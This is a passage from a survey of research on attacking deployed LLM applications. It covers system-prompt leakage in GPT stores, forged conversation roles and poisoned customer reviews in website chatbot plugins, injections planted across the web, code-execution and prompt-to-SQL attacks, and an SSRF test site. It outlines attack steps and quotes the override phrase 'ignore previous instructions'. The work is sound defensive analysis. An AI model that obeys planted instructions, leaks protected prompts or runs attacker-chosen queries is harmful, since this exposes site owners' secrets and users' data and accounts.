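Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the prompt and told each model never to reveal it. A model can't guess such a code, so an exact match proves a leak. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The other 67 aren't known to be safe, because 50 were still in the queue and the team had discarded 17. More than half of the successful attacks switched to another language, most often French.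 The test used a short artificial prompt and no real applications, so its 82% isn't a rate for app stores, but it shows that many models on sale in late 2026 still reveal a secret they have been told to protect.

### 1,200 applications on six platforms

Almost everything above concerns OpenAI's store. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: the GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They used stratified sampling, drawing from groups based on popularity, function and category, so that a few crowded categories wouldn't dominate the sample.

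They took attack prompts from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, at least seven of the ten replies had to agree in meaning, and two researchers then had to judge independently that the leak was genuine. The paper hides which platform is which:

| Platform | Leaked, out of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
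|---|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% | 84% to 93% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% | 86% to 94% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% | 89% to 96% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% | 75% to 86% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% | 79% to 89% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% | 89% to 96% |

In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked. This figure weights small and large platforms equally, so it isn't the rate for all applications in the six stores. The gap between platforms D and F is too wide to be sampling noise, but the platforms' names are hidden, so readers can't tell what D does better.

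The seven-in-ten rule can accept guesses and reject real leaks. A model that infers its instructions from its name may give much the same answer every time, which is enough to pass because the answers only have to match in meaning, not wording. An attack prompt that reveals the real text half the time would pass only 17% of the time, even though an attacker with ten tries would almost certainly get the text at least once. Odd details that no model would guess, such as a developer's phone number, are better evidence of a real leak than repetition.

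### Why telling a chatbot to keep quiet often fails

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. That doesn't show how much such instructions help, because the share among applications that didn't leak is unknown. Wei and Xue's figures put a rough limit on how much they can help. Wei and Xue counted 2,157 GPTs as defended, including every one that resisted a direct request, and direct requests still worked on 77.5% of those GPTs.

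Yang and colleagues looked for a cause inside three small open models. As a model writes, it gives each word of its input a share of attention, which determines how much that word influences the next one. The team measured the average attention on the defensive instruction (A_def) and on the attacker's request (A_adv):

defence attention ratio = A_def ÷ (A_def + A_adv)

Over 200,000 combinations of prompt, defence and attack for each model, the ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even at the first word of the reply. The team calls this attention drift. Their explanation is that the attacker's words match what the model is about to write slightly better, and that the model turns match scores into attention through an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. For two passages of equal length, the formula is approximately:

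attention on attack ÷ attention on defence ≈ e^(difference in average positive score) × (ratio of words with positive scores)

For Llama 2, the average positive scores were 0.335 and 0.242, and the shares of words with such scores were 1.54% and 1.39%. That gives a ratio of e^0.093 × 1.11, or about 1.2. The drift is well documented, but the explanation for it looks incomplete, because a 20% advantage is modest and doesn't account for the paper's examples in which the defensive instruction gets almost no attention.

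The team's remedy, AREA, adds a few trained vectors after the defensive instruction. These work like words but have no readable text. Training pushes attention back to the instruction, rewards a set refusal when someone attacks, and penalises changes to ordinary answers. Two rival methods, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the readable prompt with learned numbers. GPT-4.1 scored the results on Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 10:

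| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA stops most of the leakage with a small loss in quality, and training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor. But it needs access to the model's internals, so only the platform can install it. The team tested it on their own deployments, not in the six stores. An attacker who could somehow tell which attempts came closest to the true prompt still extracted much of its meaning, mostly as paraphrase. Because AREA also directly trains the model to refuse, its success isn't proof that attention caused the leakage.

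Wu and colleagues report a much simpler fix. They added a paragraph of plain text that gave the chatbot a decoy to recite and described common attacks, and leakage from their rebuilt GPTs fell from 96.3% to zero. However, they wrote the paragraph with those attacks in mind and did not measure its effect on ordinary answers. Other defensive text often failed in the stores, so an attacker who adapts could probably still make the GPTs leak.

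### Files and tools

Leaks are easier to define for uploaded files, because OpenAI tried to restrict access to them. A GPT with Code Interpreter keeps its files in the sandbox, and only the builder has permission to download them. Shen and colleagues found that when other users asked for a download link, the link returned an error. But if they asked the GPT to copy the file and link to the copy, the download worked. This method worked on 284 of 296 randomly chosen GPTs with Code Interpreter and on none of 154 without it. The block on direct links probably explains why Zhang and colleagues got file names from 88% of GPTs with files but contents from only 12.7%.

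This is a model-mediated vulnerability because the model's action bypassed a permission the platform had set. The attacker ends up with the original file, so there is little risk of counting text the model made up as a leak. Of 566 files that the team examined, 28.8% were copyrighted, including textbooks and a publicly listed company's internal documents.

The same study also found a conventional flaw. When a GPT searched its files, OpenAI's server sent their full text to the user's browser, hidden from view but readable by anyone who monitored the connection. This exposed 55% of the files in the GPTs tested and did not require the model to violate its instructions. Reporting both flaws only as "file leakage" would obscure the difference between them, although they need different fixes.

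Tool misuse is harder to judge. Wu and colleagues tried to make GPTs draw a police shooting, list the sandbox's top-level folders and summarise an erotic story. Direct requests worked 41% of the time, commands placed in another program's window 92%, and commands in an uploaded file 95%. They call the second method indirect prompt injection, but the user told the GPT to carry out the commands in that window. A real victim would have asked for something else, so the 92% is weak evidence of how often a planted instruction would override an innocent request.

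Some risks to users don't require an attack. Wei and Xue found 1,568 GPTs connected to outside services, of which 738 passed on users' questions. Eight collected personal details, such as email addresses, that they didn't need.

### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

Serpa and colleagues note that OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. On this view, a developer who puts a password in the prompt has made a mistake, but a chatbot that recites harmless instructions has no flaw. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) similarly studies leaked prompts as product configuration, including identity, tools, output format and when to refuse.

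The prompts from the six platforms mostly support that view. All of them revealed how the application works, but only 1.6% (about 17 applications, or 1.4% of the 1,200 tested) held access secrets such as keys to other services. Other prompts contained details of internal workflows (5.1%), private documents (4.7%), developers' personal details (2.9%) or the platform's own security rules (0.8%). These five categories may overlap, so at most about 13% of the tested applications leaked anything beyond their ordinary instructions.

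The best argument on the other side is that a competitor could copy the product, as HouYi's team said of Writesonic. This argument is stronger for a GPT with no special files or tools, because it consists of little but its instructions. The shadow GPTs suggest that such copies work. But the pieced-together prompts also produced fairly similar chatbots, so keeping a prompt secret offers limited protection for an idea that anyone can observe in use. Still, when Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract their prompts.

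All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as vulnerabilities, of medium severity, and gave some bounty recognition. OpenAI states in its public policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs with direct fixes.

As with other prompt injections, a prompt leak is best counted as a vulnerability only when it gives access to something or exposes private data. One popular travel planner's prompt contained a key to the mapping service Amap, and anyone who extracted the key could have used it at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported it, which removed the vulnerability even if the prompt still leaks.

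## Chatbot plugins on public websites

A small business can add a chatbot to its website by installing a plugin, a ready-made component that displays a chat window and passes visitors' messages to a model from a company such as OpenAI. Any mistake in the plugin affects every site that installs it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins and found two common design errors that make prompt injection easier. One lets visitors forge parts of the conversation, and the other mixes customers' reviews with the site owner's text.

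### Finding the plugins and the websites

Seven of the plugins are for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. The team searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot" and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, had no LLM-based chatbot, would not run reliably in their test setup, or could not use a site's own information. They found the other ten plugins through search engines and blog posts. These work on any website, and most are paid services. The team left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the results describe the cheaper end of the market.

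Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's HTML. The team looked for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 websites, about 0.027% of the registered domains in the archive. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

A marker shows only that the plugin's code was on the page. When the team visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the list in September 2024, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. Chatbots worked on 39 of the 84 WordPress sites, compared with 86 of the 116 sites using other plugins. The owner of a WordPress site has to open and pay for an account with the model provider, and 13 of the broken chatbots had used up their OpenAI quota. If the same share of the whole list worked (62.5%), there would be about 6,500 working chatbots, with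 a 95% interval of roughly 5,800 to 7,200.

### Forging the conversation

A chat model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the application normally resends the conversation with each new question. Each message is labelled with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the visitor's messages, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" for material the application has looked up. Model makers train their models to give system messages the most authority. This defence, known as the instruction hierarchy, works only if the application labels the messages correctly.

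Eight of the 17 plugins kept the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each question. The plugin passed it on to the model without checking for changes. An attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker asks the chatbot something and captures the request that the browser sends.
2. The attacker adds a message with the role "system", for example one that puts the chatbot in a debugging mode and tells it to reveal its instructions on request.
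3. The attacker sends the altered request with a short user message, such as "Start debugging".
4. The model receives the owner's system message and the forged one, with nothing to show which is genuine.

Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. None showed the forgery in the dashboard where owners review conversations. Plugins can fix this with ordinary web engineering, either by keeping the conversation on the server or by attaching a digital signature to each genuine message so that the server can detect changes.

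The team tried the attack on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin, which they call P1. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites, or 73%. The forged message also had more persuasive wording than the plain request, so the increase from 1% isn't due to forging alone.

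The team had no access to the real prompts, so it counted an extraction as successful if the reply had at least three sentences that read like instructions. Of the extracted prompts, 76% contained over 80% of a known template, usually one that P1's developer offered to customers. This is good evidence that most of the extracted prompts were real, but it also means that most of the leaks revealed little that was secret.

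Plain requests had worked on 80% to 95% of GPTs, so 1% is very low by comparison. About 97% of the extracted website prompts included an instruction to refuse off-topic questions, which may have helped keep the rate low. Such instructions can't fully explain the difference, since most GPTs with defensive instructions leaked too.

### How much forging helps an attacker

Kaya and colleagues simulated a water bottle shop's chatbot to separate the effect of the role from that of the wording. They tested five OpenAI models, three from Anthropic and three from Google, all released in 2024 or 2025, and ran each combination ten times. The attacks tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short Python program, or misuse a notification tool to post a malicious link where all the shop's staff would see it.

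The three versions of the system prompt were based on prompts found on live sites. The basic one made the chatbot a sales agent without strict limits. The hardened one prohibited tasks outside that role, and the strictest also specifically prohibited coding.

| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt | Basic | 54% | 41% | 28% |
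| | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strictest | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Basic | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Strictest | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Basic | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Strictest | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The column for forged system messages covers only the OpenAI models, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept just one system message. This is why forging system messages seems to make tool misuse less likely in one row. On the OpenAI models alone, ordinary user messages triggered tool misuse at most 2% of the time, compared with 30% to 60% for forged system messages.

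The paper reports that the coding attack worked in 25% to 100% of cases when an attacker could break the role boundaries and in 0% to 25% when the attacker could not. The averages for forged system messages, 24% to 98%, roughly fit the higher range, but those for forged assistant messages start lower, at 15%. The paper also reports an overall advantage of three to eight times from forging, but no single multiplier fits the table well. Against a hardened prompt, the coding attack never worked without forging but often worked with it, while forged assistant messages less than doubled the rate of tool misuse.

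Hardened prompts worked against ordinary users who wanted the system prompt or free coding help. When attackers forged messages, the hardened prompts reduced coding help but not prompt leakage. They did nothing to stop misuse of the notification tool, and all three Google models misused it every time an ordinary user message told them to. Attack success fell by 40% to 75% when the team used a language model to add rules against hijacking to the tool's own instructions.

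Most of these attacks harm only the site owner, like the direct injections against HouYi's targets, but tools widen the harm. P1 added tools in February 2025, and by April the team had found 144 chatbots using them, including 42 with tools built by the site's own developers. P1 had fixed the forging flaw by then, but the ordinary user messages in the last column didn't depend on that flaw.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's knowledge

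Fifteen of the plugins can fill a chatbot's knowledge base by scraping the visible text from the website's pages. The scrapers didn't separate the owner's product descriptions from text that customers had written. When a visitor asks about a product, the plugin typically finds the stored passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

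An attacker can therefore post a review that starts with the product's name, so the plugin will retrieve it, and continues with instructions for the model. Unlike a forged conversation, the review can affect other visitors, and it stays in the knowledge base until someone removes it. Only two of the plugins showed owners which passages the model had received.

Many plugins also gave this text more authority than it should have. Seven inserted it with the system role and one with the tool role, which carries the least authority. In the simulated shop, the team planted a review telling the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show visitors the links. On average, this worked 28% to 41% of the time when the plugin added the review to the end of the system prompt, and 6% to 13% when it used the tool role. Some of the more capable models were the most vulnerable to text in the system prompt,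 perhaps because they follow instructions there more closely.

The team found that, of 100 randomly chosen online shops with working P1 chatbots, 41 accepted reviews and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting anything on real websites, they asked the chatbots on those 36 sites questions such as why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

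The resulting 13% has a 95% interval of 8% to 21%. It covers only shops that use one particular plugin, although the abstract applies it to "e-commerce websites". It also measures only exposure, since a chatbot that repeats a review might still ignore an instruction in one. However, the team probably missed some exposed shops, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

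### One flaw, eight plugins or thousands of websites

In October 2024 the team reported the forging flaw to the developers of all eight plugins, and four replied within three days. By December, P1's developer had moved its conversations to the server and adopted stricter prompts that prohibit coding. The developer of P2, the second most popular plugin, objected that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". P2 remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six plugins still had the flaw when the paper appeared. The team also told the developers of P1 and P2 about the danger from reviews, and neither acted on it.

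The effect of P1's fix depends on what is being counted:

| Unit | August 2024, before the fix | April 2025, after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins with the forging flaw | 8 of 17 (47%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Websites with an affected plugin | About 7,800 of 10,417 (75%) | About 5,700 of 17,474 (33%) |

The fix barely changed the number of affected plugins, but it removed more than half of the affected websites, because about 7,600 of them used P1 by April 2025. Both counts are valid, since the number of plugins shows how often developers make the mistake and the number of websites shows how many sites an attacker could try, although many of those sites have no working chatbot.

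A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, so it would have at most a handful of entries for the unchecked conversation history, however many websites were affected. Researchers can estimate how many internet services are exposed by matching them to known CVEs, but only if someone has recorded the flaw. P2 and another affected plugin each had more than ten CVEs for common web flaws such as SQL injection, yet the unchecked conversation history went unnoticed for nearly two years.

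The flaw is also hard to classify as either conventional or model-mediated. These attacks are model-mediated by Ma and colleagues' test, because they work only if the model follows the forged message. But the underlying mistake, trusting data from a visitor's browser, is unrelated to language models. On the five OpenAI models, that mistake raised the success rate of the coding attack against a basic prompt from zero to 98%, so testing the model alone would have missed most of the risk.

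### Instructions already planted on web pages

Attackers can exploit an exposed chatbot only if they plant an instruction where it will read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) measured how often this happens on the open web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion page addresses, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand. They accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, as genuine without this check.

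The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight pages per million. These pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or 11 per million. The abstract gives a larger total of 15,387 injections because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. The researchers searched those specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can serve as rates.

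Even these are minimum rates, since the search missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and text inside images. The choice of search phrases also shaped the findings. The paper reports that 99% of injections tell the model to abandon its task, but a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" was bound to find mostly injections of that kind.

The results depend just as much on what a study counts as an injection. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but classed only 30 cases as injection attempts.

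Most of the injections in Common Crawl came from the websites' own operators:

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as job advertisers | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

The last row is the closest match to a planted review. It makes up less than 2% of injections but 28% of affected hosts, because an operator can put the same text on thousands of pages while a commenter usually affects only a few. That 28% is 81 hosts out of the 24.8 million. Chatbots that read customers' text therefore seem much more common than attempts to exploit them this way, although nobody has checked whether any of the 81 hosts had a chatbot.

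The researchers inferred the aims from the wording of all 15,387 injections. Some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | Do not train on this page |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 20% | Include a set phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
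| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | Email any available access keys |

Website owners wrote many of the injections to keep AI companies' crawlers away or to spoil the data they collect. Even the "disruptive" instructions include jokes, such as a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, usually because they were in headers or other parts of a page that browsers don't display.

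Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a different mix of injections. Visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, and 14.2% of injections tried to destroy data. The data came from the company's own detectors and sources rather than a search of Common Crawl, and Unit 42 gave no total from which to calculate a rate. Its most detailed example was a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it, but the team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad checker.

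Most planted instructions fail. Khodayari and Acharya took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, and 8% for the smallest models. The plugins' scrapers mostly produce such plain text. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, obeyed in five of 800 runs.

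These low rates reflect the crude instructions now on the web as well as the models' resistance. The review in the simulated shop succeeded much more often, and the team had written it for a particular chatbot and its search tool. Google, which also searched Common Crawl, found mostly pranks and experiments and few of the advanced techniques that researchers have published, but it found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. By July 2026 criminals had begun to use the method for payment fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search rankings so that AI agents would be more likely to find them.

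## Code execution attacks on deployed applications

Most of the attacks on websites and app stores ended with text that the owner didn't want. Remote code execution (RCE) is more serious, and the main study of it in running applications is LLMSmith, by Liu and colleagues (a different group from the HouYi team). They searched 11 frameworks for functions that execute code generated by a model, then attacked 51 live applications that looked likely to use such functions.

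### Tracing code execution backwards

LLMSmith looks for call chains that lead from functions a framework offers to application developers to a function that runs code, such as Python's exec. It works backward from the function that runs code, called the sink, because mapping every route through a framework would take a long time. LangChain alone had more than 1,600 Python files. LLMSmith searches the framework for files that mention the sink, maps the function calls in those files only, and finds what calls the sink. It then looks for the callers of that function in the same way, until it reaches one offered to developers. One chain in LangChain leads from a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet file, through a tool that runs Python, to exec.

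A call chain shows that a program can call `exec`, but not that an attacker's text is passed to it. The team judged that tracking the data automatically would be too slow, so they checked each chain by hand. Later tools for open-source repositories, such as TaintP2X and AgentFuzz, automate more of this checking.

LLMSmith found 51 call chains in under a minute. PyCG, the general-purpose tool it builds on, found 13 and had not finished analyzing the popular frameworks LangChain or LlamaIndex after 24 hours. Of the 51 chains, 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. The other seven included chains where an attacker couldn't control what ran, and two in the agent Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in an isolated container.

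These chains amounted to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed RCE and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The paper claims 13 CVEs, while Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit it with 11. The paper's list supports 13, since it has 14 different CVE numbers, one of which is for a flaw someone else had already found. There are fewer CVEs than vulnerabilities because three LangChain flaws share a number, two flaws in the Pandas-llm library share another, and three flaws had none when the paper appeared.

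An attacker can trigger 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities with a prompt. The other three, in LangChain and the visual builder Langflow, let an attacker run code from a loaded file or a direct request to the server, without going through the model.

Of the 17 that start with a prompt, 11 needed extra wording to get past the framework's template or the model's safety training. PandasAI, for example, wraps each question in a long template about the table and the required output. The model often overlooked a short malicious request inside it, so the template accidentally protected applications. PandasAI also restricted what generated code could do, but the team bypassed these restrictions.

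### Choosing the 51 applications

For open-source applications, the team searched GitHub for six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, and found 453 repositories. Their descriptions and README files contained 2,398 web addresses, but only four of a random 100 led to a running application. A filter cut the list to 157 addresses, and 65 of those led to a running application. The team then dropped applications that were broken, required an invitation or didn't contain a vulnerable function, which left 24.

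To find closed applications, the team searched two directories of AI products using keywords from the open-source projects' descriptions, such as "data analysis" and "csv", and added some applications from social media. This produced 136 candidates. The team removed those with dead pages and those that required payment, an invitation or complicated registration, which left 27. It also found public code for eight of the applications it had collected this way, so "closed" isn't quite accurate for the whole group.

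### Telling real execution from an invented answer

A model asked for the result of a short program can simply guess. One application displayed what looked like lines from a file, but its developer confirmed that it couldn't run code at all. The team therefore tested each application in stages:

1. **Basic use.** The application has to perform a simple calculation or print a result.
2. **Real execution.** It has to answer at least two of three questions that a model can hardly answer without running code. They involve scrambling a random string with a standard formula, decoding a string, and awkward arithmetic.
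3. **Commands.** The team tries to make the server run ordinary system commands, first with a plain request and then, if that fails, with methods for getting around restrictions.
4. **Network access.** The team tries to make the server contact a computer that it controls.
5. **Lasting control.** The team tries to make the server download and run a script that gives continuing remote access.

Some current models could probably do the arithmetic and decoding without running code, so repeating the study would require harder questions. The network test avoids this problem because a model can't fake a connection that another computer receives.

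Twenty applications passed the second stage. Sixteen ran the team's commands, and all 16 could reach the outside network. Fourteen gave the team lasting control of the server, and on four of those the team could get full administrator rights. The attacks needed no special methods on seven of the 16, wording that overrode the model's instructions on another seven, and a way around restrictions on the code on the other two. The team also attacked the database of a seventeenth application through SQL injection.

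An attacker who controls the server can also harm other users. The team altered a local copy of one application so that it gave every visitor a useless answer. In another test, the altered program recorded the access keys that visitors entered to pay for their use of a model. The application otherwise worked normally, so victims would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The other 34 applications resisted for various reasons:

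| Reason the attack failed | Open source | Closed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| It couldn't execute code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| It restricted what users could enter | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It ran code in a protected way | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The two protected applications used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the visitor's browser, so generated code never ran on the server. Pyodide makes the first visit slow and limits the choice of libraries. In the spreadsheet example, this design would move the risk from the company's server to the manager's browser, which normally keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

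### One set of attacks, several percentages

Seventeen successes out of 51 is 33%, but 13 of the applications malfunctioned, and a broken application tells us little about security. Without them, the rate is 17 of 38, or 45%. Also leaving out the ten that couldn't execute code gives 17 of 28, or 61%. It is just as easy to go the other way and divide by everything the initial searches found:

| Denominator | Open source | Closed | All |
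|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the searches found | 14 of 453 (3%) | 3 of 136 (2%) | 17 of 589 (3%) |
| Applications tested | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| Excluding malfunctions | 14 of 17 (82%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 17 of 38 (45%) |
| Also excluding those unable to execute code | 14 of 16 (88%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |

The 3% is a minimum because the team never attacked most of what it found. The 61% is useful for estimating the risk to a working application that may execute generated code. The 33% mostly reflects how well the team's search worked, since a better filter for broken websites would have raised it without any change in security.

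The team looked for applications that seemed risky, so none of these figures is the rate for LLM-integrated applications in general. A writing assistant that only displays text would rarely have been included. Even among data-analysis tools, the open-source sample favours small projects, because the filter kept only addresses on hosting services the team recognised. Liu and colleagues describe some of the applications as experimental, although others were commercial or had more than 700 stars on GitHub.

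The gap between open-source and closed applications is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of 39% to 76% for open-source applications and 4% to 28% for closed ones. The paper attributes it to attackers knowing what to target when they can read the code. That probably helped, but the team also selected the two groups differently. Every open-source application contained a function that the team knew to be vulnerable, whereas the team picked closed applications by their descriptions, and a third of those couldn't execute code. Excluding malfunctions and applications that couldn't execute code narrows the gap from about five times to three and a half. The remaining gap could come from access to the code, more careful engineering in commercial products, or closed applications that never used the vulnerable functions. The study can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that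 hiding source code makes an application safer.

The 33% success rate in the live tests also describes applications from 2023, although the paper was published in 2024. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) describes an earlier version of the paper that reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks and already had 17 successes among 51 applications. The 2024 version covers more frameworks but has the same live results.

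### Prompt-to-SQL injection

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues studied applications in which the model writes queries in SQL, the standard database language, instead of programs. The process is much like the spreadsheet application's, except that the framework runs the query and then asks the model to turn the results into an answer. In a prompt-to-SQL injection, the attacker gets the model to write a query that the attacker has no right to run.

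Developers usually prevent ordinary SQL injection by writing the query themselves and inserting the user's text strictly as data. This doesn't work when the model writes the whole query.

Researchers built a job-listings website with LangChain, ran it on GPT-3.5 and gave the chatbot full rights over the database. With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed a record and listed every user's details when simply asked to, in all 20 tries. When the researchers added rules to the prompt, simple attacks failed, but attacks that gave the model a false role or pretended to come from another user succeeded every time.

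An attacker could also plant instructions in a job advertisement. One such instruction made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This always worked in a version of the chatbot that runs one query per question, and 60% of the time in a version that can run several. A more serious instruction made the chatbot change a victim's email address while answering a user's harmless question. The attacker could then reset the victim's password and take over the account. This attack needs more than one query, so it affects only the version that can run several.

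These results depend heavily on the chatbot having full rights over the database. A read-only account would have stopped four of the seven example attacks, whatever the model generated.

The team repeated the attacks on six more models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The attacks worked on every model that could run the chatbot reliably, though on two models the email attack either left traces in the answer or got stuck in a loop after changing the address. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack. In an earlier version of the study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), the team failed to reproduce the email attack on GPT-4. The later version reports that it worked, so the first result was not proof that GPT-4 was safe.

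To see whether existing software had the same problem, the team searched GitHub for LangChain and LlamaIndex functions that generate SQL and chose five of the more popular applications that used them. For ethical reasons, it attacked local copies in isolated containers, not the public websites. Two outside security analysts had up to three hours each per application. The team also trained a small language model to write attacks and gave it 40 attempts at each goal. The goals, not all of which applied to every application, were to change the database despite the prompt's restrictions, to falsify an answer with planted text, and to change the database with planted text.

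| Model in the application | Goals the analysts achieved | Goals the automated attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The automated attacker did almost as well as the analysts with GPT-3.5, but missed most of the flaws they found with GPT-4. A study that used only automated attacks would have concluded that moving to GPT-4 fixed most of the flaws, when it had only made them harder to find.

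All five applications were vulnerable to at least one attack, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Two of the five are examples from the same repository. Another, Dataherald, has code that blocks any query that would change the database, so the analysts could only falsify an answer. If only attacks that change the database count, four of the five were vulnerable. The attacks do work on software other than the team's own test site.

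The team built four defences into LangChain. A filter allows only queries that read data. A rewriting step restricts each query to the rows the current user may see. The application can put the user's own data in the prompt, so the model needs fewer queries. A second model checks query results for planted instructions before the chatbot reads them.

The filter and the rewriting step each take about one or two milliseconds and don't depend on a model's judgement. The second model takes about 0.4 seconds and is harder to assess. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted attacks, but a language model had produced many of them by rewording the analysts' originals, and the attackers weren't trying to fool it. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, which is consistent with an actual rate of up to about 2.5%.

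### A ticket website built for testing

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian extend the idea to eight classic web flaws, including SQL injection. They found documented cases involving a language model for five of the flaws and constructed cases for the other three by analogy. In one documented case, an online shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The numbers were easy to guess, so an outsider could obtain customers' email and delivery addresses. A developer would fix this in the lookup function, as in any other online shop.

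The experiment uses a purpose-built concert-ticket website, TicketOracle, rather than a deployed product. The site is deliberately vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses that only the server can reach. TicketOracle's assistant has one tool, which fetches any address the model supplies. The attacker tries to make the assistant fetch internal administration pages that list users' details or delete accounts.

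In April 2026 the researchers tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each. They also planted a malicious review and had an innocent user ask about the concert. In that test, a hardened prompt told the model to fetch only approved addresses:

| Model | Direct attacks, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
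| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

The same vulnerable website was completely exposed with one model but withstood every attack with another. The hardened prompt blocked all direct attacks on all seven models.

The counts are less precise than they look. The researchers ran each set of ten trials in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. A model that has already refused or complied several times is likely to do so again, so ten out of ten may be little stronger evidence than one out of one. Claude's refusals, for instance, shrank from long explanations to almost single words.

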